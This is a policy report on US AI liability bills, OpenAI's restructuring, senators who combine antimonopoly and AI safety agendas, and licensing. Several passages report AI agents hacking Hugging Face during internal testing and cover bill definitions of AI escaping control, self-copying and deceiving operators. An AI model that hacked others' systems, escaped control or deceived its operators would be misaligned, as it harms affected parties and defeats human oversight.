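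Developers would have several defences. In most cases over careless design, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In a case over warnings, the developer can argue that the danger was unforeseeable or obvious, though the bill presumes that dangers are not obvious to children. Following safety regulations would help a developer's case but would not guarantee a win.

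The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep or pass stronger protections.

The bill fits chatbot cases better than the Hugging Face hack. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of who may sue does not mention companies, so Hugging Face might have had to rely on an attorney general. The strict liability clause also applies to a product's condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and OpenAI could argue that a model it was still testing had been neither sold nor distributed. Safety advocates who worry about unreleased models would need to get the clause extended to cover them.

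Two proposals from autumn 2026 address agents more directly. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc reports that it would apply to developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people who never agreed to use the AI system that hurt them.

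### Who endorsed it

Twelve organisations endorsed the AI LEAD Act when Durbin and Hawley introduced it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

| Type of organisation | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Encode |
| Antimonopoly | None |
| Children and families | Fairplay for Kids, National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Parents RISE!, ParentsSOS |
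| Lawyers and legal advocacy | American Association for Justice, Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law Project |
| Other | Bria AI, Issue One, The Human Line Project, Transparency Coalition |

On this evidence, the bill was mainly a child-safety and consumer bill with one AI safety group behind it at its launch, not a policy shared by both camps. But Encode's argument for it could have come from an antimonopoly group. Adam Billen, its vice president of public policy, said Congress had made a mistake with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. He added that the "same massive companies" that benefited from the law were now building advanced AI.

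Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and prominent antimonopoly writer, made the same comparison in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argued that liability works partly through investors, who won't finance a product likely to bring ruinous lawsuits. She wrote that lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She wanted private citizens to have stronger rights to sue, alongside enforcement by state attorneys general.

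Teachout's essay shows that AI safety and antimonopoly advocates agree on the principle of liability for harm, but she did not endorse a particular bill, so the essay does not show that they share a liability policy.

### Attempts to limit liability in 2026

The most far-reaching attempt was an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused over $1 billion in property damage, including disasters involving biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would have lost this protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had failed to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report (Legilist's *SB 3444*). A careless developer that had published both documents would therefore have been protected from lawsuits over these disasters, though not over smaller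 ones.

According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, another law professor, said that intent and recklessness are unusual standards for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought the bill was a contender for the worst state AI bill ever.

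In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection in SB 3444 and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to a Transformer report reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a stronger bill with independent audits that AI safety organisations supported. Criticism of SB 3444 probably contributed to this reversal. Most of the named critics were safety researchers, law professors and a rival company, so the episode is not good evidence of an alliance with antimonopoly groups.

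The White House had proposed its own limits in March. Its framework for a national AI law would have shielded developers from some lawsuits and had Congress preempt state laws on developer liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Under one of these limits, states could not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, for example by writing ransomware, according to the law firm Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

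By September the administration sounded very different. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee not to give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". He said the best guarantee of safety was for developers to be "liable for what they build and generate". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he said in a later interview that the companies wanted a "liability shield" while they warned that AI might destroy the world.

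The companies probably had not asked for the exemption Bessent described. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, points to two possible requests. One was OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, but OpenAI had disavowed the liability protection four months earlier. The other was Dario Amodei's proposal for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Such a waiver would concern antitrust law and would not stop a victim from suing over a dangerous model.

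Antimonopoly writers also saw the two kinds of exemption as part of one campaign. Teachout argued that companies free to collude could form a cartel that escaped the usual pressure of liability. On 22 September, David Dayen and Matt Stoller released a podcast episode titled *What Do AI Giants Really Want?* (2026), with the answer "absolutely no liability" in its subtitle. Their suspicion is reasonable after SB 3444, but it is unfair to attribute the demand to the whole industry, because Anthropic had opposed that bill.

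Bessent's position gives the two camps only part of what they want. According to Stanciuc, he and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, present existing liability law as an alternative to new safety rules. Safety advocates want both liability and new rules, because lawsuits cannot compensate victims if a catastrophe kills most of the people who could sue. Teachout also wants both liability and further safety laws.

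### Small developers and open release

Industry groups object that developers can't predict everything a model will do. NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned of "unlimited liability for unpredictable AI behaviors" in opposing a different Illinois bill. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI.

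The objection is strongest for small companies, which can least afford litigation. The AI LEAD Act has no threshold for revenue or computing power, and its definition of AI is broad enough to include simple scheduling software. The bill would also let victims collect from a business that used an AI system if the developer was insolvent. A hospital choosing between two similar products would then have a reason to buy from the richer company, and antimonopoly advocates want the opposite.

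A developer that openly releases its model's weights cannot take them back or monitor how people use them. The bill protects a developer from strict liability if someone else's substantial modification was the only cause of the harm and the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate that modification. People often strip the safeguards from open models, so a court might decide that any developer should have anticipated this.

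Supporters can reply that liability, unlike an audit or a licence, costs a developer little until its product hurts someone. Liability also rises with the harm, so a start-up selling scheduling software risks far less than a company whose model can hack a power station. This reply is convincing for negligence, which requires only reasonable care, but less so for strict liability, under which careful developers would still have to pay for insurance and lawyers.

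Another problem with exempting small companies from liability is that a developer with $50 million in assets already cannot lose more than $50 million, even if its model does $1 billion of damage. Requiring insurance for the most dangerous models would address this better than an exemption, and would not affect most small developers.

### Why OpenAI's structure united its critics

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive any returns above the cap.

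In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have received shares but given up control. For safety advocates, that control was the main legal reason to expect OpenAI to delay a dangerous but profitable model. The control had limits, as OpenAI's board showed in November 2023 when it dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and he returned within days.

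Critics of corporate power were more concerned about the nonprofit's assets. State attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity's assets must continue to serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a very valuable company and had a claim on its largest future profits. If it gave these up for less than they were worth, private investors, including Microsoft, would gain the difference.

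### The OpenAI Files and the letters

The closest collaboration between the camps was *The OpenAI Files*, which the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published in June 2025. The Midas Project is a small watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. The two groups gathered mostly public evidence about the restructuring, Altman's conduct, conflicts of interest and rushed safety work. They addressed both camps' concerns by covering the removal of the profit limits alongside complaints about safety.

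Separate groups wrote to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour organisations, led by groups including the San Francisco Foundation, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, urged Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to preserve the nonprofit's control of the company.

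The campaign therefore included both arguments, but only one of the four antimonopoly organisations described at the start of this report helped lead it. It also wasn't strictly a shared policy, because it concerned one company rather than a law.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI was also fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, xAI. In 2025 it used that case to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation.

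Nathan Calvin of Encode said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home for his private messages about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had demanded records of his group's conversations with journalists and congressional offices about the restructuring.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. OpenAI had some basis for asking Encode, which had filed a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, but the brief does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill. Responding to a subpoena, even one that a judge later narrows, can take a small nonprofit weeks of work and add legal fees, which may discourage others from joining a campaign.

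### The October 2025 settlement

OpenAI had already made its largest concession in May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, after discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. On 28 October, Bonta and Jennings allowed a revised plan to go ahead, subject to several conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, and the committee's chair may not sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

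The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows enough. In return, the restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits. Under the old structure, an early investor who put in $10 million could have received at most $1 billion. The campaign thus did more to preserve the foundation's control of OpenAI than its claim on the company's largest profits.

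Even that control may be weaker than it looks, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board and would have to overrule a business they help run.

Events since then have tested the conditions. According to Pringle, Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face hack. The company later dismissed three safety researchers. It also slowed the release of its Astra model, as campaigners had hoped a mission-controlled company would do. But OpenAI also had legal and commercial reasons for caution, so the delay is weak evidence that the settlement changed its behavior. Outside groups usually cannot enforce such terms themselves, so if Encode or the Tech Oversight Project thought the committee was failing, it would have to persuade one of the attorneys general to act.

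## Senators who combine antimonopoly and AI safety agendas

Josh Hawley, who wrote the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, is one of several senators who have worked on both corporate power and dangerous AI. These senators' bills and letters are a more reliable guide to what they want than their speeches, because criticising Big Tech carries little political risk. Reporters often call them populists, meaning politicians who see a struggle between ordinary people and a self-serving elite, though the word fits some of them much better than others.

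| Senator | Antimonopoly record | AI safety record |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri Republican | 2021 bill to ban mergers by companies worth over $100 billion | S. 2938, on federal testing of AI models |
| Richard Blumenthal, Connecticut Democrat | 2021 bill to loosen Apple's and Google's control of app stores | S. 2938, with Hawley |
| Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts Democrat | 2024 bill on competition in the Pentagon's AI contracts | 2026 letter against trade rules that keep AI code secret |
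| Bernie Sanders, Vermont independent | 2026 bill to split AI businesses from their parent companies | Planned bill to ban superintelligence |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee Republican | App store bill, with Blumenthal | Draft bill that includes a federal testing programme |
| Amy Klobuchar, Minnesota Democrat | 2021 bill to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products | Original co-sponsor of S. 1792, on whistleblowers |

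All six voted to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, but so did 93 other senators.

### Hawley and Blumenthal

Blumenthal and Hawley were both state attorneys general before they entered the Senate. Blumenthal joined the 1998 antitrust case against Microsoft, and Hawley opened an investigation of Google in 2017. Their partnership on AI began with a legislative framework they published in 2023.

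In February 2026, they introduced the GRID Act, which would make data centres secure their own power source so that households don't pay for it. Data centres would also have to disclose their current and future use of utilities, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Hawley wants companies that profit from AI to pay the costs it imposes on others, whether those are higher electricity bills or damage from AI agents that hack into other people's systems. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he said that if a recklessly made product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

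The label "populist" fits Hawley fairly well. He has broken with Trump and most Senate Republicans over regulating AI. After his party's heavy losses in the November midterms, he urged Republicans to legislate on AI before they lost their majority, and called for a moratorium on data centres. The label fits Blumenthal less well. He still works much like an attorney general, investigating companies and writing rules for them, and Newsweek reported that he had not publicly called for a full moratorium.

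### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Department of Energy to start a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass a law approving it.

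Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use would have to take part. The duty would begin when a developer takes steps to start training. The bill has no revenue threshold, so a start-up that substantially modified a large model would have the same duties as Google. But the government would run the tests, so a small company would not have to pay for an auditor.

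Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and design details. Officials would run classified tests in which expert teams tried to break the system's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. Each participant would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the testers identified.

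The tests would measure the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition includes a system escaping control, a foreign adversary turning it into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI that deceives its operators. The two senators also brought an antimonopoly concern into this safety bill by including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" in the definition.

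That concern would be hard to test. Experts can assess whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, but no laboratory test will show whether it would entrench Microsoft. The Department of Energy runs nuclear weapons laboratories and has long experience with classified research, but it does not enforce antitrust law. The bill also does not change who owns chips, cloud services or models, so it would give antimonopoly advocates little beyond an official report on competition.

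S. 2938 defines losing control very broadly, covering any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. This breadth matters less than it would in SB 53, because S. 2938 does not require companies to report incidents and uses the definition only to guide what officials look for.

### What happens to a developer that refuses

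A developer that refused to take part or withheld information would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. It also could not deploy its system, and the bill defines deploying as releasing a system, selling it or giving outsiders access to it. Because this includes selling, a refusal might force a company to withdraw models already on the market.

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that refused for 90 days to hand over a model's weights would face a minimum fine of $90 million, or about 16 hours of revenue. The ban on deployment would be a far larger penalty, because the company would lose three months of sales from its best model.

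The bill requires developers to participate in testing, but it does not require them to pass or say that the department must finish testing before release. A developer that cooperated could therefore release its model even after a terrible result. The ban on deployment also does not cover use inside the company. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so the ban would not have stopped them, although earlier government tests might have given warning.

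Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill regulation in practice, because companies must supply information or face penalties, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. It also points out that the bill provides no new money. That is a serious weakness, because the department would need expensive computers and scarce specialists to test the strongest models.

Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), promised "real transparency" from S. 2938. This would mostly benefit the government, because the tests would be classified and the bill does not require developers to publish anything. Customers and journalists would still need state disclosure laws to get information, and the bill has no clause preempting those laws.

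### The plan for permanent oversight

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. In it, the secretary would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements based on the test results, propose ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and say whether the country needed a new agency.

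The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at most tasks, work on its own for long periods and potentially change itself to escape human control. Under the bill, these options could include "potential nationalization". Asking officials to study a government takeover does not mean Hawley endorses one, but few conservative bills mention the possibility.

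The recommendations would take effect only if Congress passed another law, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This design suits senators who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do, because they can vote for testing and postpone the argument over licences. It is less suitable if the danger is close, because developers could train several new generations of models during a year of testing and a long fight in Congress.

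### The September letter

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee and had still not received a vote almost a year after they introduced it. In mid-September 2026, they wrote to congressional leaders to demand action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that AI agents' recent hacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

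The timing was good in that current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with their fears about their companies' products, and several other bipartisan efforts gained attention that week. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess, and Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

At the end of the month, Trump and Johnson met AI executives, who signed a set of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". At Hawley's hearing the next day, Blumenthal again asked for support for S. 2938. Two of Hawley's fellow Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. Roll Call reported that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to attend.

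### Warren's work on competition and trade

Elizabeth Warren has paid closer attention to competition between AI companies. In December 2024 she and Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to make the Pentagon buy AI and cloud services competitively so that it would not depend on one supplier. In April 2025 she and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, questioned Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Open Markets Institute also wanted more scrutiny of such partnerships. Warren also wrote a 2023 bill with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, to create a new technology regulator.

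On 22 July 2026, Warren and Jan Schakowsky, a Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, wrote to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, about a review of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). They accused technology lobbyists of trying to use the agreement to escape oversight (Representative Schakowsky's office, 2026). They wrote that the agreement already stops governments from demanding source code unless they have an open investigation, and that the lobbyists also wanted to bar governments from asking how a model's weights work.

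Safety regulators would need information such as code and weights before anything went wrong. S. 2938, for example, would let officials request both for routine tests. Warren wanted Greer to do the opposite of what the lobbyists wanted and give regulators access without a formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026).

Senator Warren's sources support her claim about what the industry wanted, but they do not show that the administration had agreed to it. *Warren, Schakowsky Press Trump Admin* (2026) cites a Public Citizen analysis of lobbying by trade associations that represent companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. The letter also draws on Rethink Trade, a programme of the American Economic Liberties Project. Warren and Schakowsky asked Greer whether the administration had agreed to the industry's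 demands, and whether anyone had secured such provisions by donating to Trump's campaign or to the new White House ballroom.

The letter also overstates what the agreement does inside the United States. The agreement's source code clause protects software owned by people or companies from other member countries, so it restricts what Canada can demand of OpenAI much more than what the United States can. A stricter clause could still matter in the United States, because companies and trade officials could cite it when lobbying against a state or federal bill.

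Warren's examples of harm were personalised price increases, worker monitoring, online scams, job losses and chatbots that may have led young people to hurt themselves. She did not mention pandemics or escaped AI. She therefore supports a policy that safety advocates need, but largely for antimonopoly and consumer reasons. Her work on China is closer to safety advocates' concerns. That same month, she invoked a statutory power to make the administration turn over information about how it enforces AI chip export controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

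Her accusation that lobbyists use insider connections to rig trade deals is populist. But she wants to solve the problem by giving expert regulators more information, which requires more faith in officials than populists usually have.

### Sanders on data centres, ownership and risk

Bernie Sanders has proposed the largest changes. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a proposed moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. Under Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that, among other things, required government approval of AI products before their release, gave the public a share of AI companies' wealth, prevented new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and allowed local communities to reject data centres.

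The findings in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, predictions of mass unemployment, and the net worth of several technology billionaires. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Senator Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

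A freeze on data centre construction could slow the race between developers by limiting the growth of computing power. It would also protect the companies that already have the most computing power, such as Amazon and Google, because a new cloud company could not build data centres to compete with them. An antimonopoly advocate would have good reason to ask for an exception for public projects, because the bill has none and could stop California from building a data centre for CalCompute.

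Sanders's second proposal, a bill he introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the commission's members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

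The bill would also require large companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two, according to Senator Sanders's office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Google, for example, might have to split DeepMind from its search engine. This resembles the structural separation that Narechania and Sitaraman favour, though the requirement's stated purpose is to give the public a stake in the AI business.

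Sanders's office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay 5% of that in dividends each year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a year for every American. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a figure twelve times as high. Payments that large would use up more than half the fund in a year.

Public ownership could work against the aims of both antimonopoly and AI safety advocates. The government would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI business, and would earn more if they did not undercut one another. It would also lose money whenever it delayed a profitable model for safety reasons. The commission could ignore these incentives, but millions of voters would receive the dividends and might press it to protect them.

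In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders treats both AI safety and antimonopoly as questions of control. He warns that AI could one day act independently, with catastrophic results, and asks who will own and control the future. He argues that a handful of billionaires are now deciding how much risk everyone else must accept. Forethought's researchers share his fear of concentrated power, but they would be more worried about giving the government so much of it.

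His third proposal is a ban on superintelligent AI. In an August letter to Altman, Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Sanders (2026) quoted their companies' promises to stop if their AI became too dangerous, and told them to keep those promises. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

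The planned bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some current models arguably do. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 uses a narrower definition that also requires autonomy and a potential ability to evade human control. That definition would suit Sanders and Casar better if they want to ban only machines that people cannot control.

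Sanders fits the populist label best. He calls technology executives oligarchs, and his bills would give money to every American and let towns veto data centres.

### Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hickenlooper

Marsha Blackburn wrote the app store bill with Blumenthal and Klobuchar. It would have stopped Apple and Google from forcing app developers to use their payment systems. Her office later published a draft AI bill that combines child safety rules with a testing programme whose section headings match those of S. 2938. Protecting children and musicians is a shared aim of her work on competition and AI. She shares some of the populists' targets, but she was also willing to negotiate a five-year moratorium with Cruz.

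Amy Klobuchar's main antitrust bill, written with Chuck Grassley, would have barred dominant platforms from favouring their own products over competitors'. In September 2026 she was negotiating an AI safety bill with Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, according to a Semafor report cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). She is hard to call a populist because she looks for agreement with the other party's leaders.

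Senators who worry about both monopoly and AI catastrophe tend to be populists, and John Hickenlooper, a moderate Colorado Democrat, is an even clearer exception. In a November letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he asked the two candidates for Democratic leader to support outside evaluation of AI models, protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and more competition. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human help.

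### Where they disagree

These senators all say they want to protect workers, but they would do it in different ways. S. 2938 would have officials study AI's effect on labour markets. In 2025 Hawley also introduced a bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI but would not restrict them. Sanders wants laws that prevent such layoffs, and his moratorium would require new data centres to create union jobs. Warren's letter emphasised employers' use of AI to monitor staff and decide pay and promotions.

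In early 2025 Hawley introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI, including joint research. Sanders, by contrast, wants to cooperate with China on AI risk, according to an article from The Hill reposted in prorevnews' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Seventeen senators took a similar position when they asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

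The two men could still vote for some of the same export controls. Sanders's moratorium would ban AI chip exports to any country without laws like those he wants for the United States. That would exclude China and probably most American allies. Warren wants the government to enforce its existing controls.

Hawley and Sanders differ on the size of government. Hawley would rely on lawsuits and a temporary testing programme in an existing department, while Sanders would create a cabinet-level agency and put half of the AI industry under public ownership. Hawley's bill, S. 2938, mentions nationalisation only as an option to study if superintelligence seems likely.

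Some of these senators' proposals depend on officials whom companies or the president could influence. Warren wants regulators to know more, yet she suspects Trump's trade officials of serving the companies. S. 2938 would give broad discretion to the energy secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. Liability, which Hawley prefers, offers some protection if companies capture an agency. Sanders would have Congress choose the candidates for his wealth fund's commission, but a president who disliked them all could refuse to nominate anyone.

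These disagreements limit how much the senators can do together. Hawley and Sanders both want to stop data centre construction, but they would need to agree on when it could start again. The economist Matt Hasan made a similar point to Newsweek, distinguishing a coalition that demands accountability from one prepared to halt construction nationally.

### What has passed, and what changes in January 2027

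Congress had enacted none of the main AI bills from Hawley, Blumenthal, Warren or Sanders by early December 2026. In late September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Klobuchar's narrower Take It Down Act, written with Cruz, was signed into law in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but does not address monopoly or catastrophic risk.

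The senators' greatest success on AI has been helping to preserve state laws, which have done more to regulate frontier developers than anything Congress has passed.

Democrats will take control of the Senate in January with 56 seats to 44 (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January*, 2026). They also won the House. If every Democrat supported S. 2938, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate, and Hawley would presumably be one. That rule looks unlikely to change. Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026).

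Trump can also veto any bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 11 Republicans in the Senate.

Control of committees will change more quickly. The majority party chairs every committee, so Cruz will lose the power to hold up S. 2938. Maria Cantwell is in line to replace him, but she may prefer her own framework for catastrophic risk, and Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce the bill. Hawley will also lose his subcommittee chairmanship and the power to call hearings like the one in September. Democratic chairs will find it easier to issue subpoenas, and a chief executive cannot refuse a subpoena as easily as Altman refused Hawley's invitation.

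Warren is the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, and is in line to lead it. *Elizabeth Warren Elected as No. 3 Senate Democrat* (Corky, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she will also chair the Democrats' Steering Committee, which helps decide who sits on every other committee. She could use that position to put allies on the committees that handle AI bills.

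Of these senators, Sanders may become the best placed to advance policies that both camps support. He is the top Democrat on the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where Grassley's whistleblower bill has not advanced since May 2025. If Sanders becomes chairman and Grassley reintroduces the bill, Sanders could schedule a committee vote on it. Trump would be more likely to sign a whistleblower bill written by a senior Republican than a ban on superintelligence written by Sanders.

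## The split over licensing AI developers

AI safety advocates and antimonopoly advocates disagree, with each other and among themselves, about whether AI developers should need a licence. A licensing requirement can stop a company before it has done anything wrong.

### Four policies called licensing

Strictly, licensing means that a company needs the government's permission before it trains, releases or sells an AI system, but politicians and campaigners use the word for several policies with quite different effects.

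If companies needed a licence to release a model, officials could test the finished model before deciding, but a company could still build a dangerous system and use it privately. Only a licence to train could prevent that, though officials would have to decide before the model exists, based on plans and predictions.

Registration is much lighter than licensing. A company tells the government who it is and what it is building, but does not have to wait for approval. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register.

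A public-utility licence deals with market power. An electricity company with one may have to serve every household in its area, charge approved prices and treat similar customers alike. An AI company with a similar licence might have to sell access to its models on equal terms, even to competitors.

### Altman's proposal in 2023

Licensing became a prominent idea in Congress on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

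Altman said computing power would be the easiest way to decide who needed a licence, but he preferred to base the decision on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source developers, and said the licence was meant for systems much more powerful than those of 2023.

Lindsey Graham liked the idea of licensing and compared AI to nuclear reactors, which nobody can build without a license. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Hawley said that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more.

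Critics soon accused Altman of asking the government for a moat, a barrier that would protect OpenAI from competitors. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* warned that compliance costs would hinder competition and help China catch up. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that requiring a licence to train models would concentrate power further. Both antimonopoly arguments came from critics outside antimonopoly organisations.

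Altman had partly anticipated this criticism. He told the senators that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and warned against burdens that his company could handle but a smaller one could not. That approach protects companies well behind the frontier but does not help a start-up that is about to catch up with OpenAI, the competitor OpenAI has most reason to fear.

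### The safety case for prior approval

Safety advocates want prior approval because some harms cannot be undone. An engineered virus cannot be recalled once it spreads, and fining the developer after an epidemic would not save the victims. Prior approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model. Without it, officials must find a danger themselves before they can act.

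The usual comparison is with drug approval. A company must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, normally through trials that start with a few dozen people and grow. Marcus wanted a similar review for any AI system that would reach 100 million people. The developer would present a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would check it.

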